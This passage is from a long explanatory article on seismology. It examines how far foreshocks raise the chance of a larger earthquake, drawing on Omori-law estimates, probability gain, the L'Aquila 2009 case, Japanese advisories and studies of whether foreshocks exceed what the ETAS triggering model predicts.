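where t is the time in days. Adding up the rate over a period gives the expected number N, and the chance of at least one such earthquake is 1 − e^(−N). Jones and Reasenberg (1996), in *Some Facts about Aftershocks to Large Earthquakes in California*, give average Californian values of a = −1.67, b = 0.91, c = 0.05 and p = 1.08. For a magnitude 5 earthquake, the expected number of others of magnitude 5 or more is 0.131 in the 30 days that begin a quarter of an hour later, so the chance of at least one is 12.3 percent.

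That is about twice Jones's figure, but the window is six times as long and the count includes earthquakes of equal size. Over five days, counting only earthquakes at least 0.1 magnitude units larger, the formula gives about 8 percent, which is within the uncertainty of Jones's 6.5 percent for magnitude 5.

The chance also falls quickly as time passes without a larger earthquake. Jones found that the mainshock was most likely in the first hour and that the chance then fell roughly in inverse proportion to the time elapsed. In Jones and Reasenberg's table, the 12.3 percent chance falls to 2.8 percent for a 30-day period starting a week after the magnitude 5, and to 1.1 percent for one starting a month after it.

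| Source | Region | Quantity | Window | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jones (1984) | San Andreas system | Mainshocks of magnitude 5 or more with foreshocks | 1 day, 5 km | 35% |
| Agnew and Jones | California | Moderate mainshocks with foreshocks up to 3 units smaller | 3 days, 10 km | 50% |
| Jones (1985) | Southern California | Earthquakes of magnitude 3 or more that preceded any larger one | 5 days, 10 km | 6% |
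| Jones and Reasenberg | California | Chance of magnitude 5 or more after a magnitude 5 | 30 days, same sequence | 12.3% |
| USGS, older page | World | Earthquakes that preceded a large one | 3 days, "nearby" | Just over 6% |
| USGS, current page | World | Earthquakes that preceded a larger one | 1 week, "nearby" | About 5% |

The current worldwide figure is lower than the older one despite covering a longer window, so the two can't come from the same count. Both are best read as roughly one in twenty.

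The 50 percent and 6 percent figures are consistent. Suppose every earthquake has the same chance s of preceding a larger one, and the magnitude of the larger one follows the Gutenberg–Richter law. With b equal to 1, magnitude 5 earthquakes are ten times as common as magnitude 6 earthquakes, but each is a tenth as likely to precede a magnitude 7. A magnitude 7 is therefore as likely to have a foreshock near magnitude 5 as one near magnitude 6. The number of foreshocks per mainshock is s × b × ln(10) for each unit of magnitude difference, or about 0.14 when s is 6 percent. Over three units it is 0.41, not far below Agnew and Jones's 50 percent, and it grows linearly with the magnitude range, as theirs does.

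The calculation also implies that every difference in magnitude between foreshock and mainshock should be equally common. Reasenberg (1999), in *Foreshock occurrence before large earthquakes*, found this pattern in a worldwide catalogue, within the range it covers. Page, Felzer and Michael (2014), in *Foreshocks Are Not Predictive of Future Earthquake Size*, conclude that the share of earthquakes that become foreshocks is consistent with ordinary triggering.

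Reasenberg also found that foreshocks were about twice as common worldwide as the Californian model implies. They were most common in shallow subduction zones, where one plate slides beneath another, and less common than average on faults like the San Andreas, where the two sides slide past each other. A rate measured in California may therefore be too low for Japan, Chile or Kamchatka.

### Probability gain

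Shwartz also quotes Ellsworth as saying that foreshocks have predictive value only if seismologists can distinguish them from ordinary earthquakes. This is true of a definite prediction of a large earthquake, but because earthquakes cluster, a small one raises the probability of a larger one even if seismologists can't tell whether it is a foreshock.

Seismologists measure the increase by the probability gain:

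G = P(t) / P₀,

where P₀ is the long-term chance of a large earthquake in some area and period, and P(t) is the chance given what has happened up to time t. The International Commission on Earthquake Forecasting for Civil Protection's *Operational Earthquake Forecasting* (2011), a report by ten scientists whom the Italian government appointed after the L'Aquila earthquake, gives the example of a long-term chance of 0.01 percent that rises to 1 percent after some small earthquakes. The gain is 100, but there is still a 99 percent chance that no large earthquake will come.

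According to the commission, short-term models often give gains of 100 to 1,000, but the chance of a destructive earthquake typically stays below 1 percent a day. The long-term chance is very small because large earthquakes on a single fault are centuries apart. The more active faults in Abruzzo, the region around L'Aquila, have a large earthquake about every 500 to 2,000 years. If a fault has one every 500 years, the chance on any given day is about 1 in 180,000, and a gain of 1,000 raises it to about 0.5 percent.

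A prediction can also be very likely to come true but have little gain. Someone who predicts an earthquake above magnitude 4 somewhere in Italy next year will almost certainly be right, but the long-term chance is already close to 100 percent, so the gain is close to 1.

Any alarm system performs badly when probabilities are low. If officials raise an alarm whenever the chance reaches 1 percent, about 99 alarms in 100 will be false. If they wait for 50 percent, they will miss nearly every large earthquake, because the chance almost never gets that high. The commission therefore recommends publishing the probability itself, which gives more information than a yes or no.

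On a particular fault, the chance depends strongly on how many small earthquakes the fault normally has. Agnew and Jones derived a formula for this, which in simplified form is

P = pq / (r + pq).

Here p is the long-term chance of a large earthquake on the fault over three days, q is the share of such earthquakes that have a foreshock of the size just observed, and r is the expected number of ordinary earthquakes of that size nearby in three days. Suppose p is 1 in 10,000 and q is a third. Then P, the chance that a large earthquake follows, is about 0.4 percent if ordinary earthquakes of this size strike once a year, and about 4 percent if they strike once in ten years. A small earthquake is stronger evidence on a quiet fault because it is less likely to be an ordinary one.

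Agnew and Jones found that the chance of a large San Andreas earthquake within three days reached 1 percent after a magnitude 3.6 earthquake on the Carrizo Plain, but only after a magnitude 5.3 at San Gorgonio Pass. Under the Gutenberg–Richter law, earthquakes of magnitude 3.6 and above are about fifty times as common as those of 5.3 and above.

These estimates also depend on how often individual faults produce large earthquakes, which is unsettled. On 24 March 2009 a magnitude 4.8 earthquake struck near the southern end of the San Andreas fault. Michael (2012), in *Fundamental questions of earthquake statistics, source behavior*, compared two published methods for calculating the chance that a magnitude 7 would follow within three days. Reasenberg and Jones's model gave 0.09 percent, and Agnew and Jones's gave 4 percent, more than forty times as much.

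Reasenberg and Jones extrapolate from small earthquakes to large ones with the Gutenberg–Richter law, while Agnew and Jones start from a separate estimate of how often the fault has a large earthquake. That estimate allows for characteristic earthquakes, which are large ruptures that recur on the same stretch of fault more often than the small earthquakes there would suggest. When Michael gave both methods consistent inputs, the long-term chance of a large earthquake was 0.01 percent. The magnitude 4.8 earthquake raised it to 0.035 percent under the Gutenberg–Richter law, a factor of 3.5, and to 1.3 percent with characteristic earthquakes, a factor of 130.

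It is not clear which is right. The commission notes that early support for the idea of characteristic earthquakes came from traces of prehistoric ruptures along the San Andreas fault, and that researchers have used more recent data of the same kind to argue against the idea. A 1.3 percent chance for a particular fault is therefore much less certain than Jones's 6 percent, which comes from counting many earthquakes.

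### L'Aquila, 2009

In January 2009, small earthquakes became more frequent around L'Aquila in central Italy. People felt many of them, and some schools evacuated. The largest of these, a magnitude 4.1, struck on 30 March. Shortly before 11 p.m. on 5 April, a magnitude 3.9 earthquake shook the city, and at 3:32 the next morning a magnitude 6.3 earthquake killed 309 people.

Officials also had to deal with a series of amateur predictions from Gioacchino Giuliani, a technician at a nearby physics laboratory, who based them on radon gas measurements. The media reported the predictions widely, and at least two were false alarms. The commission found no evidence that he had given the authorities a valid prediction of the mainshock.

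A week before the mainshock, seismologists could have calculated that the chance of a large earthquake was well above normal but still low. Jordan, who chaired the commission, estimates in *Lessons of L'Aquila for Operational Earthquake Forecasting* (2013) that the small earthquakes had raised this chance perhaps a hundredfold. He adds that a false alarm was more than 100 times as likely as a missed earthquake, which puts the chance of a large earthquake below 1 percent. The average Californian formula gives about a 0.1 percent chance of a magnitude 6.3 earthquake in the week after the magnitude 4.1 earthquake. This is only a rough check, since it ignores the earlier months of activity and any difference between Italy and California.

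Italy had no regular short-term forecasts at the time. Its geophysics institute began issuing experimental 24-hour forecasts on 7 April, the day after the mainshock. *Real-time forecasting following a damaging earthquake* (Marzocchi and Lombardi, 2009) describes the experiment. Later tests showed that the forecasts tracked the aftershocks well.

Before the mainshock, government scientists had said that nobody had a validated method of predicting earthquakes, that swarms were common in the area and that a much larger earthquake remained unlikely. On 31 March the Major Risk Commission, the government's advisory body on hazards, met in L'Aquila and concluded that there was no reason to consider a series of small earthquakes "a sure precursor of a strong event".

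All of this was correct, but the officials did not emphasise that the chance had gone up. Jordan thinks few seismologists would call the Major Risk Commission's conclusion complete. At a press conference before the meeting, Bernardo De Bernardinis, the deputy head of the Civil Protection Department, went much further, saying that, according to scientists, "there is no danger, because there is an ongoing discharge of energy".

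That statement was wrong. A magnitude 6.3 earthquake releases well over two thousand times as much energy as a magnitude 4, so a hundred magnitude 4 earthquakes would release only about 4 percent of the energy of one 6.3. Small earthquakes therefore can't use up the energy of a large one, and because earthquakes cluster, each small one temporarily raises the chance of a larger one. De Bernardinis treated the small earthquakes as evidence of safety, which was a worse mistake than claim (c), that a small earthquake is no evidence about what will follow.

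Some residents relied on such statements. After the magnitude 3.9 shock, Vincenzo Vittorini's family debated whether to spend the night outside, as was the local custom after an earthquake. He remembered hearing that each shock made a major earthquake less likely, and he persuaded them to stay inside. The building collapsed and killed his wife and daughter.

Jordan argues that Giuliani's predictions drew the authorities into answering a yes-or-no question about whether a larger earthquake was coming. They could not answer it, and their reassurances sounded like a no. A better answer would have been that the chance was many times higher than usual but still below 1 percent, and that people in weak buildings might want to sleep elsewhere for a few nights. It is hard to say how many people would have acted on this. The six countries the commission studied had not systematically worked out which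 precautions make sense when the chance of an earthquake is far above normal but still low.

The commission concluded that the information available before the mainshock was not enough to identify the small earthquakes as foreshocks, and that no one had yet found a precursor that reliably signals a large earthquake. It recommended that the government publish short-term probabilities regularly, in quiet periods as well as in a crisis, and agree in advance on the probability at which each measure takes effect. Jordan adds that scientists should supply the probabilities and leave civil authorities to weigh the cost of precautions.

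In October 2012 an Italian court convicted six scientists and De Bernardinis of manslaughter. An appeal court acquitted the scientists in 2014 and reduced De Bernardinis's sentence, and Italy's highest court upheld that decision in 2015.

### Japan's advisories

Japan's week-long advisories, such as the one for the area off Sanriku in April 2026, mean that the chance of a larger earthquake is higher than usual but still small. They cover two areas off the Pacific coast, the Nankai Trough in the southwest and the trenches off Hokkaido and Sanriku in the north.

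The Japan Meteorological Agency used the Nankai procedure for the first time on 8 August 2024, after a magnitude 7.1 earthquake off Miyazaki in Kyushu. It put the chance of an earthquake of around magnitude 8 or more within a week at about one in several hundred. The government's long-term estimate at the time was 70 to 80 percent within 30 years, or roughly one in a thousand per week if spread evenly. The estimated chance therefore rose only a few times over, far less than at L'Aquila, because the long-term chance was already so high. Even so, the prime minister cancelled a foreign trip, railways slowed some trains and several towns closed their beaches during the summer holidays. No larger earthquake followed that week.

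The northern procedure was first used after a magnitude 7.5 earthquake off Aomori on 8 December 2025, and again in April 2026. No giant earthquake followed within a week in either case. The Californian formula gives about a 1.3 percent chance of an earthquake of magnitude 8 or more in the week after a magnitude 7, close to the agency's estimate of 1 percent for this zone.

If the stated probabilities are right, there was about a 98 percent chance that all three advisory weeks would pass without a giant earthquake, so the fact that they did is not evidence that the probabilities are too high. Properly testing a figure of one in a hundred would take hundreds of advisories, so the agency has to rely on past cases from around the world.

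### Kamchatka, July 2025

On 20 July 2025, a magnitude 7.4 earthquake struck off Kamchatka. Ten days later a magnitude 8.8 struck the same area, which made the 7.4 a foreshock. The Californian formula gives a chance of about 0.6 percent that an earthquake of magnitude 8.8 or more will follow a 7.4 within ten days. Doubling that chance, as Reasenberg's worldwide comparison suggests, gives a little over 1 percent. The 8.8 was therefore unlikely, but still possible under the usual clustering rates.

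The magnitude 7.4 earthquake in Kamchatka came ten days before the mainshock. That is too early for it to count as a foreshock in Jones's study of southern California, which used a five-day limit, or in the current USGS figure of 5 percent within a week. A one-week advisory like Japan's would have ended three days before the mainshock. The gap was longer still at Iquique, Chile, in 2014, where a magnitude 8.2 earthquake came 15 days after a 6.7.

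A month-long advisory would have covered both Kamchatka and Iquique, but on average it would catch only about a quarter more large earthquakes than a one-week advisory, and people would have to stay on alert more than four times as long. The chance of a larger earthquake falls quickly after the first one, so about four-fifths of the chance over a month comes in the first week.

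## Whether there are more foreshocks than ordinary triggering predicts

If real earthquake catalogues contain more foreshocks than the ETAS model produces, ordinary triggering does not fully explain foreshocks. Seismologists have looked for this excess for more than twenty years and still disagree about whether it exists, even when they use the same catalogue.

An excess of foreshocks would favour the preparatory hypothesis. In one common version, part of a fault begins to slip slowly before the mainshock, without shaking the ground. Seif, Zechar and colleagues, in *Foreshocks and Their Potential Deviation from General Seismicity* (2019), describe the slip as loading small patches that are weaker than the main fault and break first. The foreshocks and the mainshock then have a common cause and need not trigger one another. This process would add foreshocks to those that ordinary triggering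 produces.

The basic test has four steps:

1. Fit the ETAS model to a real catalogue.
2. Use the fitted model to simulate many artificial catalogues, often a thousand.
3. Pick out mainshocks and foreshocks in the real and artificial catalogues by the same rule.
4. Work out how often the artificial catalogues have at least as many foreshocks as the real one.

If they rarely do, either something besides ordinary triggering is producing foreshocks or the fitted model is wrong.

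### Studies that found no excess

Felzer, Abercrombie and Ekström (2004), in *A common origin for aftershocks, foreshocks, and multiplets*, found foreshock patterns that agreed with ordinary triggering. According to Seif and colleagues, Felzer's team used only earthquakes above magnitude 5.6 and did not simulate catalogues.

Christophersen and Smith (2008), in *Foreshock rates from aftershock abundance*, showed that the measured foreshock rate depends strongly on how researchers define foreshocks, aftershocks and clusters. *Is the Number of Foreshocks Underestimated?* reports that the rate they found in Southern California was largely compatible with ETAS when they used one consistent definition of a cluster.

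Marzocchi and Zhuang (2011) did compare real catalogues with simulated ones, for Southern California and Italy, and again found agreement. They used earthquakes of magnitude 4 or more and counted the mainshocks that had at least one foreshock. Seif and colleagues object that this count treats a mainshock with one foreshock the same as a mainshock with twenty. The magnitude limit also excludes about 97 percent of the earthquakes above magnitude 2.5, assuming a b-value of 1.

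Seif, Mignan and Wiemer (2013), in *Short-term foreshocks in Southern California and Italy revisited*, found the same agreement using a similar method. They looked for foreshocks of magnitude 4 or more within three days and 10 kilometres of mainshocks of magnitude 6 or more. When they added much smaller earthquakes, they found unusual activity before some mainshocks, including Landers in 1992 and L'Aquila in 2009. However, they called activity unusual if it would be very unlikely with earthquakes occurring independently at a constant rate. Earthquakes cluster, so ordinary triggering often produces activity that is unusual in this sense.

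### Studies that found an excess

Lippiello and colleagues compared ETAS with earthquake catalogues from Southern California, Northern California, Italy and Japan. They counted an earthquake as a mainshock if no larger one struck within 100 kilometres in the three days before it or the half day after. They counted as its foreshocks all earthquakes of magnitude 2 or more in the preceding 12 hours that were within 2 kilometres of it in California, 5 in Italy and 10 in Japan.

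When the model was adjusted to give mainshocks the right number of aftershocks, the simulated catalogues had too few foreshocks in all four regions, whichever parameters were tried.

One possible explanation for the gap was that the real catalogues are missing aftershocks, because the waves from a large earthquake hide many small ones in the minutes and hours after it. A model fitted to the remaining aftershocks would underestimate triggering and therefore predict too few foreshocks. Lippiello and colleagues tested this by deleting simulated earthquakes that a larger one would have hidden. The gap shrank but did not close, because a large foreshock also hides the small earthquakes that follow it.

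They also found a mismatch in the distances between foreshocks and their mainshocks. In ETAS, this distance depends mainly on the size of the foreshock, because the foreshock triggers the mainshock. In the real catalogues, foreshocks were spread over a wider area before larger mainshocks, much as aftershocks spread over a wider area after larger mainshocks. Earthquakes missing from the catalogues would not explain this, since they affect the number of foreshocks much more than the distances. But Seif and colleagues found no sign that the foreshock area grows with the size of the mainshock. They suspect that the pattern, which Lippiello's group had reported in earlier papers, comes from having different numbers of earthquakes at different mainshock magnitudes.

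The mainshocks in this study were also mostly small, with magnitude classes starting at 2, 3 and 4, so the findings may not apply to a magnitude 7 earthquake.

Seif and colleagues used larger mainshocks, from magnitude 4.5 up, and counted foreshocks down to magnitude 2.5. They first checked whether ETAS could reproduce the number of aftershocks, because a model that fails this check is no use for judging foreshocks. In Northern California and Italy, no version they tried reproduced the number well enough, so they did not test foreshocks there. *Multi-regional foreshock statistics and the role of small magnitude events*, an earlier conference abstract by Seif, Mignan and Wiemer (2014), had reported a preliminary excess that grew stronger when several regions were combined. The later paper supports an excess only in Southern California.

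For Southern California, they chose a version that sets α, which controls how fast triggering grows with magnitude, equal to the b-value. This version matched the aftershock numbers in 77 percent of the cases they checked with space and time windows, compared with 44 percent when α was free and 43 percent when the parameters varied from place to place. Setting α equal to b would normally make the branching ratio infinite, but their magnitude cap of 7.5 keeps it finite.

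For each real mainshock, they calculated the chance that a simulated one would have at least as many foreshocks. They then added the logarithms of these chances and compared the total with 1,000 totals from simulated mainshocks. They repeated the test for four ranges of mainshock magnitude, four minimum foreshock magnitudes and eight windows of time and distance (3 or 10 days, and 3 to 40 kilometres). The real catalogue had significantly more foreshocks than the simulations in 110 of these 128 tests. If ETAS were right, about six tests would have shown this by chance.

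The 110 results are weaker evidence than they look, because all 128 tests use the same small group of mainshocks and every foreshock in a small window is also in the larger ones. In the window of 3 days and 10 kilometres, only six of the 137 mainshocks were of magnitude 6 or more, and they had 0, 2, 2, 7, 10 and 12 foreshocks. Seif and colleagues estimate the excess for such mainshocks at anywhere from 1 to 12 foreshocks each.

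Shearer and Chen (2015), in *Analysis of Foreshock Sequences in California and Implications for Earthquake Triggering*, also found that common triggering models did not reproduce the rate of foreshocks well and failed to reproduce the swarm-like character of the real sequences. This suggests fluids as another explanation for the excess, because they drive many swarms and can produce small earthquakes whether or not a mainshock follows.

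### The Southern California exchange

In 2019, seismologists began to study foreshocks with a new catalogue of Southern California that includes far more small earthquakes than the ordinary one. Trugman and Ross (2019), in *Pervasive Foreshock Activity Across Southern California*, used it to study mainshocks of magnitude 4 or more between 2008 and 2017. Laboratory experiments and theories of how earthquakes start suggest that nearly all earthquakes should have foreshocks, but earlier studies had found them before fewer than half. Trugman and Ross thought the missing foreshocks might have been too small to detect.

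They found that activity was significantly above the local background rate before 72 percent of the mainshocks. The elevated activity typically lasted about two weeks. The same method applied to the ordinary catalogue gives only 46 percent.

However, Trugman and Ross compared the activity with a constant background rate, not with ETAS. Suppose a place averages 20 small earthquakes in 20 days. If they occurred independently, the chance of 32 or more in that time would be less than 1 percent. But a single magnitude 4 earthquake can easily add a dozen small aftershocks, so ordinary clustering makes such counts much more common. Both the cascade and preparatory hypotheses predict activity above the background rate, so the 72 percent figure can't be used to distinguish them.

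In *On the statistical significance of foreshock sequences in Southern California* (2020), van den Ende and Ampuero used a different statistical test and found significantly raised activity before only 15 of 46 mainshocks, or 33 percent. When they also allowed the background rate to vary over time, only 18 percent of the sequences remained unexplained.

*Reassessing Foreshock Activity in Southern California* (Moutote et al., 2021) then compared the new catalogue with ETAS itself, which allows for earthquakes triggering one another. About 19 percent of mainshocks had more activity before them than the model could explain.

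| Study | What the activity was compared with | Share of mainshocks with unusual activity |
|---|---|---|
| Trugman and Ross | Constant local background rate | 72% |
| Same method, ordinary catalogue | Constant local background rate | 46% |
| Van den Ende and Ampuero | Background rate, with a different test | 33% |
| Van den Ende and Ampuero | Background rate that varies over time | 18% |
| Moutote and co-authors | ETAS | 19% |

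Most of the difference therefore comes from the choice of comparison. A 2025 study by Khan and colleagues, described in Eos' *Are we really seeing more foreshocks with enhanced catalogs*, came to a similar view. When they simply counted small earthquakes near larger ones, the share of mainshocks with foreshocks was high and about the same in the ordinary and more detailed catalogues. Using the statistics of past earthquakes was better, but the result depended on which statistical description they chose.

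The remaining 18 or 19 percent is several times more than chance alone would explain. At the usual 5 percent threshold, about one mainshock in twenty would look unusual by chance.

Location may explain part of the excess. Manganiello, Herrmann and Marzocchi, in *Anomalous foreshock activity in southern California is associated with zones of high heat flow* (2021), used different statistical methods and still found sequences that ETAS could not explain, which they associated with high heat flow. Seif and colleagues had also noticed that many of the places where ETAS predicted too few aftershocks were close to geothermal areas known for swarms. If heat and fluids produce the extra activity, it may be more a sign of local rock conditions than of an approaching mainshock.

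### Whether the fitted models create the excess

Jiancang Zhuang, a statistician who works on the ETAS model, argues in the conference abstract *Testing foreshock hypothesis against the ETAS model* (2020) that earlier studies found an apparent excess of foreshocks because their ETAS models had too little clustering or biased parameters. A model with too little clustering produces too few foreshocks, so any real catalogue will seem to have too many. Some parameters, including c, which sets how soon triggering begins to fade, are especially hard to estimate when the catalogue lacks the small earthquakes just after a large one.

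Zhuang also doubts that a separate process could add foreshocks without changing anything else, because in ETAS the same triggering produces foreshocks and determines how large the biggest aftershock usually is.

Bouchon and colleagues (2013) reported that earthquake activity accelerated far more strongly before large earthquakes on plate boundaries than ETAS predicts. Felzer and colleagues (2015) replied that incomplete data and unsuitable ETAS parameters could have produced the difference.

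The study by Seif and colleagues is open to a similar objection. From their parameters, one can calculate how many earthquakes above magnitude 2.5 an earthquake directly triggers in two of their models:

| | α free (rejected) | α equal to b (used for the test) |
|---|---|---|
| Triggered by a magnitude 3 | 0.8 | 0.13 |
| Triggered by a magnitude 6 | 24 | 200 |
| Share of magnitude 6 earthquakes directly triggered by a smaller one | 85% | 33% |

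Both models come from the same catalogue, but the rejected one would produce far more foreshocks. Seif and colleagues chose between them by looking at the aftershocks of earthquakes of magnitude 4.5 and above. This is a good check on how much large earthquakes trigger, but it provides little evidence about how much is triggered by the much smaller earthquakes that make up most foreshocks. The excess might therefore be smaller in a model that fits small earthquakes better. The rejected model doesn't solve this problem, because it gives large mainshocks too few aftershocks.

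Lippiello and colleagues have a better answer to this objection. They varied several parameters, including c, and simulated the loss of small earthquakes, but their simulations still produced too few foreshocks. This does not meet Zhuang's full demand that nobody reject ETAS until they have shown that no version of it can reproduce the real foreshocks. That standard is very hard to meet. The model used by Seif and colleagues has seven triggering parameters, and they warn that it could fit almost any individual sequence if these were allowed to change over time. A more practical standard would be to fix the parameters on one part of a catalogue, including its small earthquakes, and count the foreshocks in another.

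Seif and colleagues conclude that a different process generates foreshocks, but add that it could still be a form of triggering with different parameters. Finding more foreshocks than one version of ETAS predicts is therefore evidence against that version, and only weaker evidence for slow preparation.

### The ETAFS model

Lippiello and colleagues built the preparatory hypothesis into a model of their own, the Epidemic-Type Aftershock and Foreshock Sequence model, or ETAFS. It starts with an ordinary ETAS catalogue and then gives each earthquake in it some extra foreshocks. The average number is

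N = K_f × 10^(α_f(m − m₀)),

where m is the magnitude of the coming earthquake, K_f is the average number of extra foreshocks for an earthquake of the smallest magnitude, m₀, and α_f controls how fast the number grows. With the values in *Is the Number of Foreshocks Underestimated?* (m₀ = 3, K_f = 0.05 and α_f = 0.54), a magnitude 5 earthquake has 0.6 extra foreshocks on average and a magnitude 7 has about 7.

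The model times these foreshocks by running the Omori law backwards, so they become more frequent as the coming earthquake approaches. It draws their magnitudes from the Gutenberg–Richter law but keeps them below that earthquake's magnitude.

In the model, the whole group of earthquakes comes from one underlying process, and the later earthquake does not cause the earlier ones. A thunderstorm can similarly bring wind first and rain later without the rain causing the wind. The simulation generates the last event first because its magnitude sets the size of the group.

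ETAFS matches the foreshocks in the four catalogues well, but this is not strong evidence for the model because Lippiello and colleagues chose K_f and α_f to reproduce the observed numbers. They also gave foreshocks the same spread of distances as aftershocks because the catalogues showed that pattern. They say they have no physical justification for the backwards Omori law and expect other formulas to work about as well. They acknowledge that only a test on future earthquakes could show whether the extra foreshocks improve forecasts.

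### How the declustering rule changes the count

The number of foreshocks in a real catalogue also depends on the declustering rule. *Is the Number of Foreshocks Underestimated?*, from October 2026, measures the effect for a common method called nearest-neighbour declustering. For each pair of earthquakes, the method calculates

η = t × r^D × 10^(−bm),

where t is the time between them, r is the distance, D describes how earthquakes are spread over the map, and m is the magnitude of the earlier one. It links each earthquake to the earlier one with the smallest η, provided that η is below some threshold.

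The rule can therefore link a large earthquake to others across longer times and distances than it can a small one. This works well for aftershocks, which usually follow a larger earthquake. But a foreshock is smaller than its mainshock, so the rule uses the smaller magnitude of the pair and may miss the link.

The paper calculates η using the magnitude of the later earthquake instead of the earlier one, which amounts to running the catalogue backwards. If a magnitude 3 is followed by a magnitude 5 and b is 1.06, this makes η about 130 times smaller, so the method is much more likely to link the two earthquakes.

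The paper compares the two rules on 1,000 artificial ETAS catalogues and 1,000 ETAFS catalogues, where the true links are known. The standard rule found too few foreshocks among small earthquakes in both, and the reversed rule came closer to the truth. The two rules differed little for larger earthquakes. In the real Southern California catalogue, the reversed rule found almost 30 to 40 percent more foreshocks in some magnitude ranges, and a larger share of mainshocks had at least one.

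The extra foreshocks need not be a sign of preparation, because the standard rule also missed foreshocks in the ETAS catalogues, which have no preparatory process. The simulated triggering was fairly weak, with a branching ratio of about 0.15, while both fits by Seif and colleagues imply roughly 0.4 for earthquakes above magnitude 3. Stronger clustering might change the size of the bias.

This makes it risky to compare foreshock rates between studies that use different rules. The problem is smaller within a study that applies the same rule to real and simulated catalogues, because the rule should miss similar shares of foreshocks in both. Seif and colleagues did this and found an excess in 81 percent of tests with nearest-neighbour declustering and 86 percent with simple windows. The declustering rule alone is therefore unlikely to have created their excess, although the bias would cancel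 completely only if real and simulated clusters had the same structure.

### An excess does not identify a foreshock

Jones found that about 60 in 1,000 earthquakes of magnitude 3 or more in Southern California were followed by a larger one within five days. Suppose the excess is real, with ordinary triggering accounting for 40 of those 60 and slow preparation for the other 20. Someone who had just recorded one of the 1,000 earthquakes would still not know whether it belonged to either group, and the chance of a larger one would still be about 6 percent.

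The discovery would not even raise that 6 percent, because Jones counted real earthquakes, which already included foreshocks of both kinds. It would show that ETAS, which would have predicted 4 percent in this example, underestimates the chances. Correcting it would improve the average forecast. But claim (b), that nothing observable distinguishes a foreshock beforehand, would be false only if the 20 earthquakes had some feature that seismologists could measure at the time and that most of the other 980 lacked.

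The studies of the excess have not yet found such a feature. Lippiello and colleagues obtained all their results by combining many sequences. Their model predicts fewer than eight foreshocks above magnitude 2 within 10 kilometres on the day before a magnitude 7 earthquake. These would look like isolated bursts rather than a steady build-up. They note that ETAFS can't yet produce forecasts because a forecaster would first have to tell foreshocks from ordinary earthquakes. Shearer and Chen likewise found that foreshock properties do not reliably predict the mainshock's size.

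Seif and colleagues think the excess may be easiest to detect in the smallest earthquakes, because there are so many of them. But small foreshocks may be too difficult to pick out as they happen, according to *Faint foreshocks foretell California quakes* (2019), a news report on the study by Trugman and Ross. The foreshocks of one earthquake are also mixed up with the aftershocks of others.

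## Attempts to recognise a foreshock sequence while it is under way

Seismologists have looked for a sign that would identify a foreshock sequence before its largest earthquake, which would refute claim (b). They have compared foreshocks with swarms across a whole catalogue, tracked the b-value after large earthquakes, and re-examined the last minutes before a mainshock in Turkey. In China in 1975, local officials ordered an evacuation during a foreshock sequence, hours before the mainshock.

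### Foreshocks and swarms in Southern California

In *Are Foreshocks Fore-Shocks?* (2024), Zaccagnino, Vallianatos and colleagues asked whether clusters that lead to a sizeable earthquake look different beforehand from clusters that don't. They sorted the Southern California earthquakes of magnitude 2.5 or more from 1981 to 2022 into 5,486 clusters. In each cluster they looked only at the earthquakes before the largest one, and compared only clusters with at least five such earthquakes.

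Earthquakes before the largest one in a cluster counted as foreshocks if the largest reached magnitude 4.5, and as a swarm otherwise. This threshold is a compromise, because a higher one would leave too few foreshock clusters to analyse and a lower one would leave the swarms with hardly any range of magnitudes. Other thresholds between 4.0 and 5.5 gave similar but statistically weaker results. The labels differ from the usual ones, since small earthquakes before a magnitude 4.4 count as a swarm here.

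For each property, they measured the largest gap between the distributions for foreshocks and swarms. The p-value is the chance of a gap at least that large if there were no real difference, and they required it to be 0.001 or less.

| Property before the largest earthquake | Foreshocks compared with swarms | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Number of earthquakes | More | 3 × 10⁻¹⁴ |
| Area covered | Larger | 6 × 10⁻¹¹ |
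| Variation in magnitude | Wider | 1 × 10⁻²⁶ |
| Duration | No significant difference | 0.39 |
| Earthquakes per unit of area and time | No significant difference | 0.03 |
| Trend in magnitude | No significant difference | 0.08 |

The magnitudes did not climb as the largest earthquake approached, and a longer build-up did not mean a larger mainshock.

Ordinary clustering could produce at least some of the differences they did find. With a b-value of 1, each earthquake above magnitude 2.5 has a 1 percent chance of reaching 4.5. A cluster of six earthquakes then has about a 6 percent chance of including one that large, and a cluster of a hundred has about a 63 percent chance. Clusters that reach magnitude 4.5 will therefore tend to contain more earthquakes, and clusters with more earthquakes usually cover more ground. The wider range of magnitudes comes partly from how the clusters are labelled,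 because every earthquake in a swarm must be smaller than 4.5, while foreshocks of a magnitude 6 can be anything up to 6. Running the same comparison on simulated ETAS clusters would show whether any difference remains.

A property with a tiny p-value may also still be poor at sorting individual clusters. Suppose that 5 percent of clusters lead to an earthquake of magnitude 4.5 or more and the rest are swarms, and that 60 percent of the foreshock clusters cover a large area, compared with 20 percent of the swarms. Out of 1,000 clusters, 30 foreshock clusters and 190 swarms would then cover a large area. Seeing a large area would raise the chance of such an earthquake from 5 to 14 percent, even though the p-value could be arbitrarily small with enough clusters. An observer would also have to judge the cluster before it was complete, without knowing whether the largest earthquake had already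 happened.

Zaccagnino and colleagues think that a large region of crust close to failure produces both the bigger clusters and the bigger mainshocks, without the small earthquakes causing the large one. A large earthquake can also occur without foreshocks. Months of small earthquakes preceded the L'Aquila earthquake of 2009, but no such sequence preceded the magnitude 6.2 Amatrice earthquake of 2016, which occurred on a similar type of fault in the same mountains.

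They conclude that foreshocks are of little use for short-term forecasts in Southern California, which is fair if it means that nobody can reliably identify them. Their claim that foreshocks carry no information about the size or timing of a later earthquake is too strong. Their own results link larger clusters with larger mainshocks, and Jones's counts show that even one small earthquake raises the chance of a larger one for a few days.

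### The b-value traffic light

In *Real-time discrimination of earthquake foreshocks and aftershocks*, Gulia and Wiemer (2019) proposed using the b-value of the small earthquakes that follow an earthquake of magnitude 6 or more to tell whether a larger one is still to come. Laboratory and field studies have found that the b-value falls when the stress on the rock rises. A large earthquake usually relieves the stress close to its fault, and the b-value there rises by about 20 percent on average. But if the earthquake has added stress to a neighbouring fault that was already close to failure, the b-value may fall instead.

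The method has four steps:

1. Work out which fault plane broke, and select the earthquakes within 3 kilometres of it.
2. Calculate the b-value there for the years before the large earthquake.
3. Leave out the first hours or days after it, when the catalogue is missing the most small earthquakes, and calculate the b-value for the rest.
4. Compare the two. A rise of 10 percent or more gives a green light, a fall of 10 percent or more gives a red one, and anything in between is yellow.

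Red means a larger earthquake is much more likely than usual, and green means the largest has probably already happened. Gulia and Wiemer call the 10 percent limits somewhat arbitrary.

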